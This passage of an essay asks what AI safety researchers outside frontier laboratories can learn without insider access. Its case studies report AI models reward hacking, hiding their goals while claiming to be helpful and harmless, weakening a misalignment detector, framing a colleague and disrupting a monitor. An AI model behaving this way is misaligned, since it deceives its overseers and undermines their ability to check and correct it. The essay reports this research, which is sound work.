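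The researchers then varied the training data to find the cause. Secure code produced no misalignment. When the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, most of the misalignment disappeared, as Evans explains in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. That code still had flaws, so the flaws alone could not be the cause. It seems to matter that the assistant is giving flawed code to someone who doesn't know it is flawed.

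The team also fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, and it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model did. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, its other misbehavior also appeared only after the trigger. Even training on numbers with bad associations, such as 666, caused some misbehavior.

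Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to a post by Evans that thezvi quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*. The survey was small, as Evans later acknowledged, but it helped answer people on social media who said they had expected the results all along. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), who worked at OpenAI, also called the effect surprising in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, so laboratory staff do not seem to have already known about it and kept it private.

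The discovery required contributory expertise. Betley and his colleagues had to build a clean data set, fine-tune several models, decide that an odd answer was more than noise, and design comparisons that could have proved them wrong. They did not need to train a large model from scratch or know how OpenAI had trained its models. In the fractal model, fine-tuning and testing is a small field of its own, and they had contributory expertise in it.

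The team did rely on laboratories for materials. It used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to customers, and it adapted its examples from a data set that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and others used in 2024 to study hidden behaviour in models.

### Inside GPT-4o

OpenAI's researchers first tested whether other training data would produce the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with right and wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of these subjects produced broad misalignment, while training on right answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

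The researchers then looked for a cause in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these numbers down into a few components, called features, from a very large stock. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a person can often recognise what kind of text sets it off. From 2.1 million features, the researchers took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad fine-tuning. To find out which of them caused the misbehaviour, they changed the activations directly:

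*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

Here *h* is the model's activations at one layer, *d* is the direction of the feature and *α* is how far the researchers shift the activations along *d*. Some features made the original GPT-4o misbehave when *α* was positive and made the misaligned models behave better when it was negative. The researchers kept the ten that worked best. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters.

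This suggests an explanation. A model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains, from the text it first trains on. When fine-tuning rewards bad answers, an easy way to produce them is to imitate someone malicious, and the model then picks up that character's other habits too. The feature may also be useful as a warning, because it became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that just 120 examples of secure code were enough to reverse the damage, at least on the company's tests.

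Outsiders could have done some of this work in June 2025, but not on the same models.

| Part of the study | What OpenAI used | What outsiders could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | GPT-4o | The same, through OpenAI's paid service |
| Checking whether safety training matters | Internal versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini without it | Tests on open models at an early stage of training |
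| Rewarding wrong answers with reinforcement learning | o3-mini | Similar experiments on open reasoning models |
| Finding and steering features | GPT-4o's activations and a sample of its original training data | Similar analysis of open models |

Some outside researchers were already studying emergent misalignment. In the same month, researchers at Imperial College London reported that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or even advice about extreme sports could cause it. Wang and colleagues note that models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent. OpenAI recommended these open models to other researchers.

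Academics have since done a closely similar feature analysis. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Bonn and the Lamarr Institute, compares features in four open models before and after bad fine-tuning. Features for deception and manipulation grew stronger, and those for the assistant's identity grew weaker. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also reports that some features weaken. By adjusting a single feature, the Bonn group could raise a well-behaved model's misalignment rate to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Their work came about a year after OpenAI's, but other researchers can inspect the models and documents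 they used.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests two explanations in a released Qwen model. The model may treat the bad examples as evidence about what sort of character wrote them, or the misbehaviour may be a by-product of training, because some adjustments that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour. The researchers found a small set of directions, present before fine-tuning, that seemed to represent the malicious character. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the adjustments to the weights left it at 26.6%. This counts against the by-product explanation, though only for one model.

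*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as contested and notes that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

### Cheating in real training

No company would deliberately train a product on hidden security flaws. In November 2025 Anthropic published a more realistic version of the experiment. The team of 21 people included contributors from Redwood Research, CyberScoop reported. They used coding environments from the development of Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. In each environment, a model attempts a programming task and software scores the result. Some environments had loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. Researchers call exploiting these loopholes reward hacking.

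The team told the model about the loopholes in advance, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them, so the study does not show how often a model would find such loopholes unaided. But once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. When asked about its goals, it reasoned that it really wanted as much reward as possible and that people would not like this, then replied that it aimed to be helpful and harmless.

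The researchers also let the model help with the code for their own safety study. The Decoder reported that it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming.

Outsiders could not have run this experiment, because they did not have Anthropic's environments, but they could have thought of it from published work. Five months earlier, Wang and colleagues had reported that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, even though it scored zero on their main misalignment test. They warned that reward hacking might lead to broader misalignment if developers failed to detect it.

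The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) explain in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that they did not know the details of Anthropic's training or have access to Claude's weights. They could not tell whether the result held for other models, and called this "a blocker" for their plans to study how reward hacking causes misalignment.

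They rebuilt the experiment with the open models Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, a public set of programming problems, three loopholes and about 70,000 invented documents. When the instructions described the loopholes, all the models learned to cheat under most settings, despite being told not to. When only the documents described the loopholes, the Olmo models learned to cheat and the gpt-oss models did not. The table shows how misaligned the Olmo models were afterwards, and the average covers six tests.

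| Model and run | Average misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages depend heavily on one test, which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague. This test accounts for more than four-fifths of the total in the smaller model's first run. The smaller model also became slightly more misaligned after the same training without any loopholes, so reward hacking may not explain all of its score. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the models cheated consistently but that their misalignment was inconsistent.

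Anthropic had also reported that the invented documents did not cause misalignment by themselves, but in the institute's version they did for the larger model of each family.

These researchers were skilled enough to build the whole training process, and they published most of it. But they had to change the model, the environments and the training method all at once, so they could not tell which change weakened the effect. Anthropic's staff could have tested these changes one at a time. By talking with them at length, the institute might have learned which difference to investigate first.

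### Remedies that hide the problem

Outsiders have been more successful in testing the remedies. OpenAI's 120 examples of secure code removed the misalignment as measured by a set of ordinary questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines whether such repairs hold beyond those questions. Evans, whose team did the work, described three repairs to 80,000 Hours: mixing the bad examples with many good ones, retraining the model on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this context, so that it can learn the behaviour without taking on a bad character. Anthropic had found this effective in its own study.

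All three made the model look almost fully aligned on basic questions. But when a question resembled the original bad examples, the misalignment came back. In one experiment, the team trained a model on recipes that were normal, except that those with fish or seafood included something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when a user asked how to make money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when the user asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

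A company that tested its repaired model on general questions would miss this. Anthropic's model had shown the same pattern, behaving well in conversation but not in programming. Evans's team did not need access to a laboratory to show that several common remedies could produce this pattern.

### Whether laboratory talk would have helped

The survey is the best evidence that academics need only their own research skills. If Betley had asked experienced colleagues whether training a model on insecure code would make it praise Hitler, they would probably have told him to work on something else. He found the effect because his team was working directly with a model and followed up on a strange answer.

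The team later made a similar discovery by accident. When they fine-tuned a model on 19th-century names for birds, it began to behave as if it were living in that century, citing the electric telegraph as a recent invention. Laboratories fine-tune models constantly, yet outsiders reported both effects. Researchers who spent more time with laboratory staff might have worked more on what the staff already considered important.

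A well-informed reader could also choose a good next experiment from the published paper and public argument about it, without access to conversations inside the laboratories. In the week the paper came out, thezvi listed several experiments. His top priority was to repeat the test on a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. This would help to show whether the fine-tuned model was merely reversing the rules it had learned as an assistant. By April, Evans (2025) had reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that the effect appeared in models before any training on human preferences. OpenAI's tests on models without safety training addressed much the same question.

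One objection is that a surprising effect may not be important. An academic who does not know how companies train models could spend a year explaining a quirk of a data set that nobody would use. Some of the best evidence that the effect matters came from inside the companies. Laboratories keep "helpful-only" models, which will answer almost any request, to measure how dangerous a model could be without safeguards. Evans said some of Anthropic's helpful-only models had turned out to have malicious tendencies that nobody intended. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users without being asked.

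These are probably the clearest examples of the effect arising by accident, in models that staff use to develop new models. Outsiders could not have chosen to study them. Evans also said his team finds it harder to study whether good habits generalise in the same way, because it lacks the laboratories' tools for the later stages of training.

But in these examples, outsiders mostly needed models, tools and facts. If an Anthropic researcher had mentioned over lunch that the helpful-only models were behaving oddly, an academic would have had a better question but still no model to test. Such conversations would help more when outsiders can already run several experiments and have to pick the most realistic one. They could learn, for example, which loopholes models find in practice, or how companies mix safety training with training on code.

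How much academics need to know therefore depends on what they want to claim. Betley's team, with only their own skills, could show that narrow fine-tuning can corrupt a model. To claim that the same is likely to happen to a commercial product, they would need to know what the company rewards, how often its models cheat and what it does when they cheat. Interactional expertise would help them ask about this, but only the company could answer, as METR found with OpenAI's thresholds.

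The two groups also overlap. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study of AI safety, describes the field as a "trading zone" between universities, companies, non-profits and governments, held together by researchers with mixed credentials. Contributors from Redwood worked on Anthropic's study. According to *A Case for Model Persona Research*, the non-profit Center on Long-Term Risk came to both emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting through its own research agenda. Evans's team has collaborated with Anthropic on measuring character traits inside models, but Evans said he knew only what Anthropic publishes about how it uses such methods.

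### Choosing between 92 pairs of proposals

If laboratory talk helps people choose better questions, people with access to it should be better at telling strong research proposals from weak ones. Nobody has tested this directly. The closest study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), measures whether AI models can predict which proposals experienced safety researchers prefer.

Baig was on Anthropic's fellowship programme and the other two worked at Anthropic, but they recruited their ten experts from outside the company. The experts came from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, an independent research centre, and had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. They judged 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, which started from the questions behind 93 human proposals. Four experts scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs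 and revised their scores. This took about ten minutes per proposal.

Before the discussions, experts agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, experts who had not talked to each other agreed 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when an expert reported strong confidence after discussion.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one expert was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts agreed with these choices 77% of the time. A stricter method gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others did no better than chance, so an isolated academic could not have used any of these models in place of an experienced colleague.

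The 77% figure measures how much outsiders agreed with one another when the choice was fairly clear. It does not show that they were right, because nobody carried out the proposals, or whether laboratory staff would have chosen better, because none served as judges. The low agreement on the full set suggests that domain-specific discrimination is weaker among these researchers than among the physicists who all ignored Weber's paper. But the physicists had known Weber for decades, while the safety researchers were reading unfamiliar proposals, sometimes outside their own specialty.

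The recorded discussions suggest what more contact with laboratories could change. In 23% of the disagreements, the experts had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 9%, one of them did not know about earlier work. People who had tried the technique could settle some of these, especially if they were willing to discuss unpublished failures. They would be less help with the 21% in which the experts weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, or the 17% in which someone had misread the proposal.

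Researchers could test whether laboratory talk improves judgement by asking laboratory staff and outsiders to predict the results of the same experiments before anyone runs them. Betley's survey was similar, but its respondents judged results the team already had.

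## Ways to learn laboratory practice without working there

Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment without help from laboratory staff, but could not say how likely the effect was in a commercial product. Outsiders who want to answer such questions can learn about laboratories in several ways. Some let them talk with staff, some give them practice training models, and a few do both.

### The parts of an employee's position

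A 2026 proposal divides an employee's position into five parts, and a partial insider can have some without the others. Access covers the model's weights, its training data, and the company's code and incident records. Resources include computing power, internal tools and the company's best AI agents. Information covers how the company trains its models and what it plans to train next. Influence ranges from writing a memo to vetoing a release. Constraints include confidentiality agreements, shares in the company and the awkwardness of criticising friends.

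Many employees lack some of these too. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

The five parts make it easier to see what an outsider has negotiated. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. The table shows what Apollo gets, based on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

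| Part of an employee's position | What Apollo gets at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Access | Selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Resources | Tools and computing power for its own tests |
| Information | Conversations with researchers who can explain the records |
| Influence | Two public reports |
| Constraints | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

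The proposal also advises organisations on becoming partial insiders, listing the most valuable steps first. An organisation should begin by finding out how earlier collaborations worked, including what access the outsiders got, what they gave up and where negotiations stalled. Little of this is in print, so the organisation has to ask people who took part. It should then get to know the staff who would have to approve its access. A small joint project can serve as a trial. For example, an academic with a promising result on an open model might ask a company to repeat the experiment on a closed one.

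The organisation should then try to become the obvious one to consult on a narrow topic and earn a reputation for keeping its word. It should also sort out its legal structure and computer security before anyone asks about them.

Researchers who follow this advice can still criticise laboratories. On this view, criticism blocks access less often than people fear, and the freedom to criticise may be the main advantage a partial insider has over an employee. That may be a little optimistic, since METR admits that its need for good relations with companies affects what it writes. The advice also suits organisations better than individuals, because a doctoral student far from San Francisco is unlikely to have a lawyer, or a friend at OpenAI who can vouch for them.

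### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

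This is much more contact than METR's earlier three-week placements allowed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at Anthropic that autumn at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. That is about half a year of one person's work, which is still less than an ordinary fieldworker's stay.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman,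 OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule is defensible because a visitor may misremember a remark or mistake one engineer's opinion for fact. But a company is unlikely to confirm in writing some of the most useful things a visitor hears, such as which safeguard the engineers privately distrust. Apollo's staff can still use such remarks to decide where to look, so the conversations may improve their judgement a good deal while adding little to the evidence that readers can see.

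The informal side of laboratory practice matters because, as Apollo Research argues, many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. For example, someone who sits near the engineers may learn within a week or two whether they take monitoring alarms seriously, which testing the finished model cannot show.

### Research under laboratory supervision

Fellowships let outsiders do research as well as talk to researchers. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, some of whom work at frontier laboratories, for about three months, and some fellows stay longer. Mentors in the Anthropic Fellows Program come from Anthropic, which offered fellows starting in mid-2026 $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. These fellows work mainly with open models and models that any customer can use. They can learn how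 Anthropic's researchers choose and criticise experiments without necessarily seeing the company's unreleased models.

A mentor can correct a fellow's mistakes before they waste much time. A fellow who brings a surprising graph to a meeting every week gradually learns which surprises are probably bugs and which deserve another month of work. Papers seldom teach this, because they leave out the results that turned out to be bugs. The fellow gains contributory expertise in research and some interactional expertise in what the mentor's colleagues do.

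Few people can get this training. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that admission is now nearly as competitive as Harvard's. A fellowship also requires several free months, which rules out many people with a permanent job or young children. Fellows may hope the company will hire them afterwards, which gives them a reason to be tactful about it, and those it does hire are no longer outside researchers.

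### Hiring people who used to work there

An organisation can save time by hiring someone who already has laboratory experience. Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier laboratories. One such person can teach colleagues a good deal, such as what a training team would have tried before giving up on a disappointing result.

Researchers move in both directions between laboratories and outside organisations. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their careers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo and later joined OpenAI. Jasmine Wang interned at OpenAI, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and then returned to OpenAI. When people like them leave for a laboratory, the outside organisation loses some expertise but may gain a well-informed contact there.

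How quickly a former employee's knowledge goes out of date depends on what they know. The habit of checking whether a model has seen the test questions should last for years. Knowledge of a company's current training methods may be useless within months, just as Collins's answer about underground detectors was out of date after he had stopped going to meetings. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, someone who left the company a year ago has missed about two years of change at the earlier pace.

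Former staff also lose touch with a company's culture. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from the company's commercial side, but that it was probably different now. A less careful former employee might describe the company of 2023 as if nothing had changed.

Confidentiality agreements generally stop former staff from repeating what they know, but not from using their judgement. Shares are a more awkward problem, because Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A former employee may therefore have to sell their shares or evaluate a competitor's models instead. Some governments and members of the public may distrust an evaluator with even a past connection to the company.

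### Practising on open training pipelines

Anyone who can program can learn to train models on a small scale. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the data, code and final weights of its Olmo models, along with versions saved partway through training. A researcher can start from one of these versions, change one thing in the next stage of training and see how the finished model differs. They can also train a small model from scratch with the same tools.

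By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 1 billion parameters that learns from 20 billion tokens needs

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

A good AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations in three and a half days, and renting it would cost a few hundred dollars. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²⁴ operations. That is about a hundredth of California's threshold and far beyond most academics' budgets, but they can download the model and experiment with its later training.

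A first attempt will probably fail, which is useful because the researcher has to work out what went wrong, as the British laser builders did. The loss may suddenly rise, the same documents may appear twice in the data, or a reward meant to encourage correct code may encourage code that skips the tests.

A researcher who does small training runs gains contributory expertise in training at that scale, which becomes referred expertise when they use it to judge a large run. They still will not know what a company does differently, as the UK AI Security Institute's team found when it tried to reproduce Anthropic's result. If Davidson is right about scale, small runs may also mislead them about which techniques work in large ones.

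Practising on open pipelines first makes later conversations with laboratory engineers more useful. Someone who has made a mistake while training a model can ask an engineer how the company caught the same mistake, and is more likely to notice if the answer is vague. Open pipelines are also the only route that does not require personal connections.

### Shared offices and meetings

Outsiders learn much of what they know about laboratories through informal conversation. AI safety researchers are concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where many have friends or former colleagues at AI companies. At centres such as Constellation in Berkeley, people from different organisations work in the same building and talk most days.

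Talking regularly with laboratory staff helps make up for what companies keep out of print. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's publication review was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most of the comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look. Researchers sometimes did not start projects they expected would be hard to publish. Outsiders can't tell from the papers alone which questions researchers avoided, but they may get some idea from these conversations.

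Laboratory staff cannot freely discuss secrets, so this route is better for learning how people argue than for learning facts. It is also slow, since a conference provides only a few days of conversation a year. Someone who shares an office with laboratory researchers might reach a useful level of expertise in a year or two, but nobody seems to have measured this. The costs include rent in two very expensive places and, for many people, a visa.

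### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The United States has placed outsiders at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Resident inspectors work at a plant every day but are employed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses it. They walk through the plant, attend meetings, read maintenance records and watch tests, but they do not run the reactor.

Nuclear inspectors arrive with considerable expertise. They take courses in reactor technology and practise on a control-room simulator, where they can make an operator's mistakes without damaging a reactor. An evaluator can similarly practise on an open model such as Olmo.

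Federal rules require a nuclear plant to give inspectors office space and the same access as its regular employees, subject to security and radiation checks. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors don't need the plant operator's consent to return, whereas METR and Apollo have only the access that companies agree to give them.

The commission has long limited how many years an inspector may spend at one plant, usually to seven. An inspector who stays too long may befriend the staff or start to regard a recurring fault as normal. The limit reduces this risk, but each time an inspector moves, the commission loses someone at that plant who knew which pump always leaked and which manager gave straight answers.

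Inspectors who are at a plant every day can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors were at the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own review criticised both the company and the commission's oversight. Inspectors had seen some of the signs, such as acid deposits, but had not recognised what they meant together.

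An AI company changes its systems far more often than a power plant does, so seven years would be a very long posting there, and an inspector would have trouble learning what normal operation looks like before it changed. The legal right to enter, a separate employer and a fixed limit on each posting would still be useful there.

### Ethicists among engineers

Ethicists have also tried working alongside technical teams, with mixed success. *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics* (Tigard, 2025) argues that ethicists should spend months with developers instead of reviewing a finished product. Tigard told developers that he had come to help rather than police them. This probably gets an ethicist invited to more meetings, but an evaluator can't honestly promise it, because their findings may delay a release.

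*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 70 workshops with engineering teams at Google between 2019 and 2025 and lists 23 ways such workshops fail. Engineers may find the ethical questions irrelevant to their project, junior staff may stay silent, or the team may decide that the facilitator does not understand the technology. According to the paper, facilitators need interactional expertise to avoid this last failure. It cites earlier interviews in which engineers engaged more fully when the interviewer could connect an ethical question to a specific technical feature of their work.

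This is some of the most direct evidence that fluency changes how technical staff treat an outsider, but it is not strong. The teams had volunteered, and Lange and colleagues did not formally measure whether the workshops changed what the engineers built. Most of the group also worked at Google at the time, so they had advantages a true outsider would lack. However, they cite studies that placed social scientists in research laboratories and recorded changes in what the laboratories' own scientists considered and did.

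Ethicists in two large biomedical AI projects funded by the US government had a harder time. The funders had asked for ethics to be part of the research but tied continued funding to data collection targets. In interviews with 17 people involved, several said the ethicists joined too late to affect the design. One team wanted a community council to advise on data collection, but the council's budget was unavailable for a year, and collection started without the council. Another team held office hours, but visitors mostly asked technical questions.

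These ethicists were officially part of the projects but had little influence, and becoming more fluent would not have released the council's budget. An AI company could likewise give an embedded evaluator a desk and a badge but not invite them to the meetings where staff decide what to train.

### When staff stop talking

All the routes that rely on conversation require employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

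Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He considered talking to METR his job. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a similar account from Balesni, who said OpenAI had complained of too much talk with outside safety organisations and implied a leak of company secrets, which Balesni denied. Wang said OpenAI had instead cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it.

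OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company has not published the specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). METR declined to comment to NPR.

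Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons for not describing them publicly. But Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that other employees now cannot tell what is allowed. If so, a cautious engineer will answer only what an evaluator asks. Outsiders would then no longer hear the half-formed doubts and passing remarks from which Collins learned most.

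The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. The three had also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four assessors with which it signed agreements in November, so the formal channel has survived. It is harder to know what has happened to informal conversation, because nobody would announce that it had stopped.

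### A shared outlook

People who spend years among specialists may adopt their assumptions along with their language. Transformer argues that AI safety is particularly at risk of this because its researchers often share funders, offices, friends and homes. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder.

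Critics say this closeness lets weak ideas pass without enough scrutiny. Some academics who study language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods because they pay too little attention to mainstream research. Other critics compare studies of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They think the ape researchers were a close-knit group who saw what they hoped to see. These critics take the risk from scheming seriously and want stronger evidence for it.

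Defenders of close ties reply that such ties save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that strangers need vetting, but he can just message someone he knows. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that this is like three years elsewhere. Many researchers therefore post their work online and get detailed comments within days.

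Both sides have a point, because people who comment quickly can still share a blind spot. The experts in Baig's study, who came from this community, often disagreed about which proposals were better, which is slight evidence against complete groupthink. But they could still have shared a belief about which problems deserve proposals, and their disagreements about individual proposals would not have revealed it.

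An outsider can reduce the risk while keeping the contact by showing drafts to a competent person who has no friends at the company, or by working with more than one company. METR has studied both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside, which few employees of either have done. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would serve the same purpose as the limit on nuclear inspectors' postings, although they would have to learn each new company's systems.

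### The routes compared

The times below are rough estimates for someone who already knows machine learning, except in the rows on inspectors and ethicists.

| Route | What the outsider gets | How long it takes | Who can get it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluation | Talk, facts and some practice with internal tools | Weeks to months | Staff of a few organisations that companies trust | Redactions and dependence on the company's goodwill |
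| Supervised fellowship | Practice, and talk with a mentor | Three or four months, sometimes longer | A small share of applicants | A reason to please a possible employer |
| Hiring former staff | A colleague's past practice and contacts | Immediate, but some of it ages within months | Organisations that can attract them | Confidentiality agreements and possible conflicts over shares |
| Open training pipelines | Practice on a small scale | Days for a first small run, perhaps a year to become good | Anyone who can program and rent a chip | No view of what companies do differently |
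| Shared offices and meetings | Talk | A year or two | People who can live near laboratory staff and whom the staff welcome | High rent, and a risk of adopting the group's assumptions |
| Residence backed by law, as at nuclear plants | Talk, facts and daily observation | Years | Government inspectors | New legislation, and lost local knowledge when inspectors move |
| Joining an engineering team as an ethicist | Talk, and sometimes a part in the design | Months | People whom a team or its funder invites | Often little influence over decisions |
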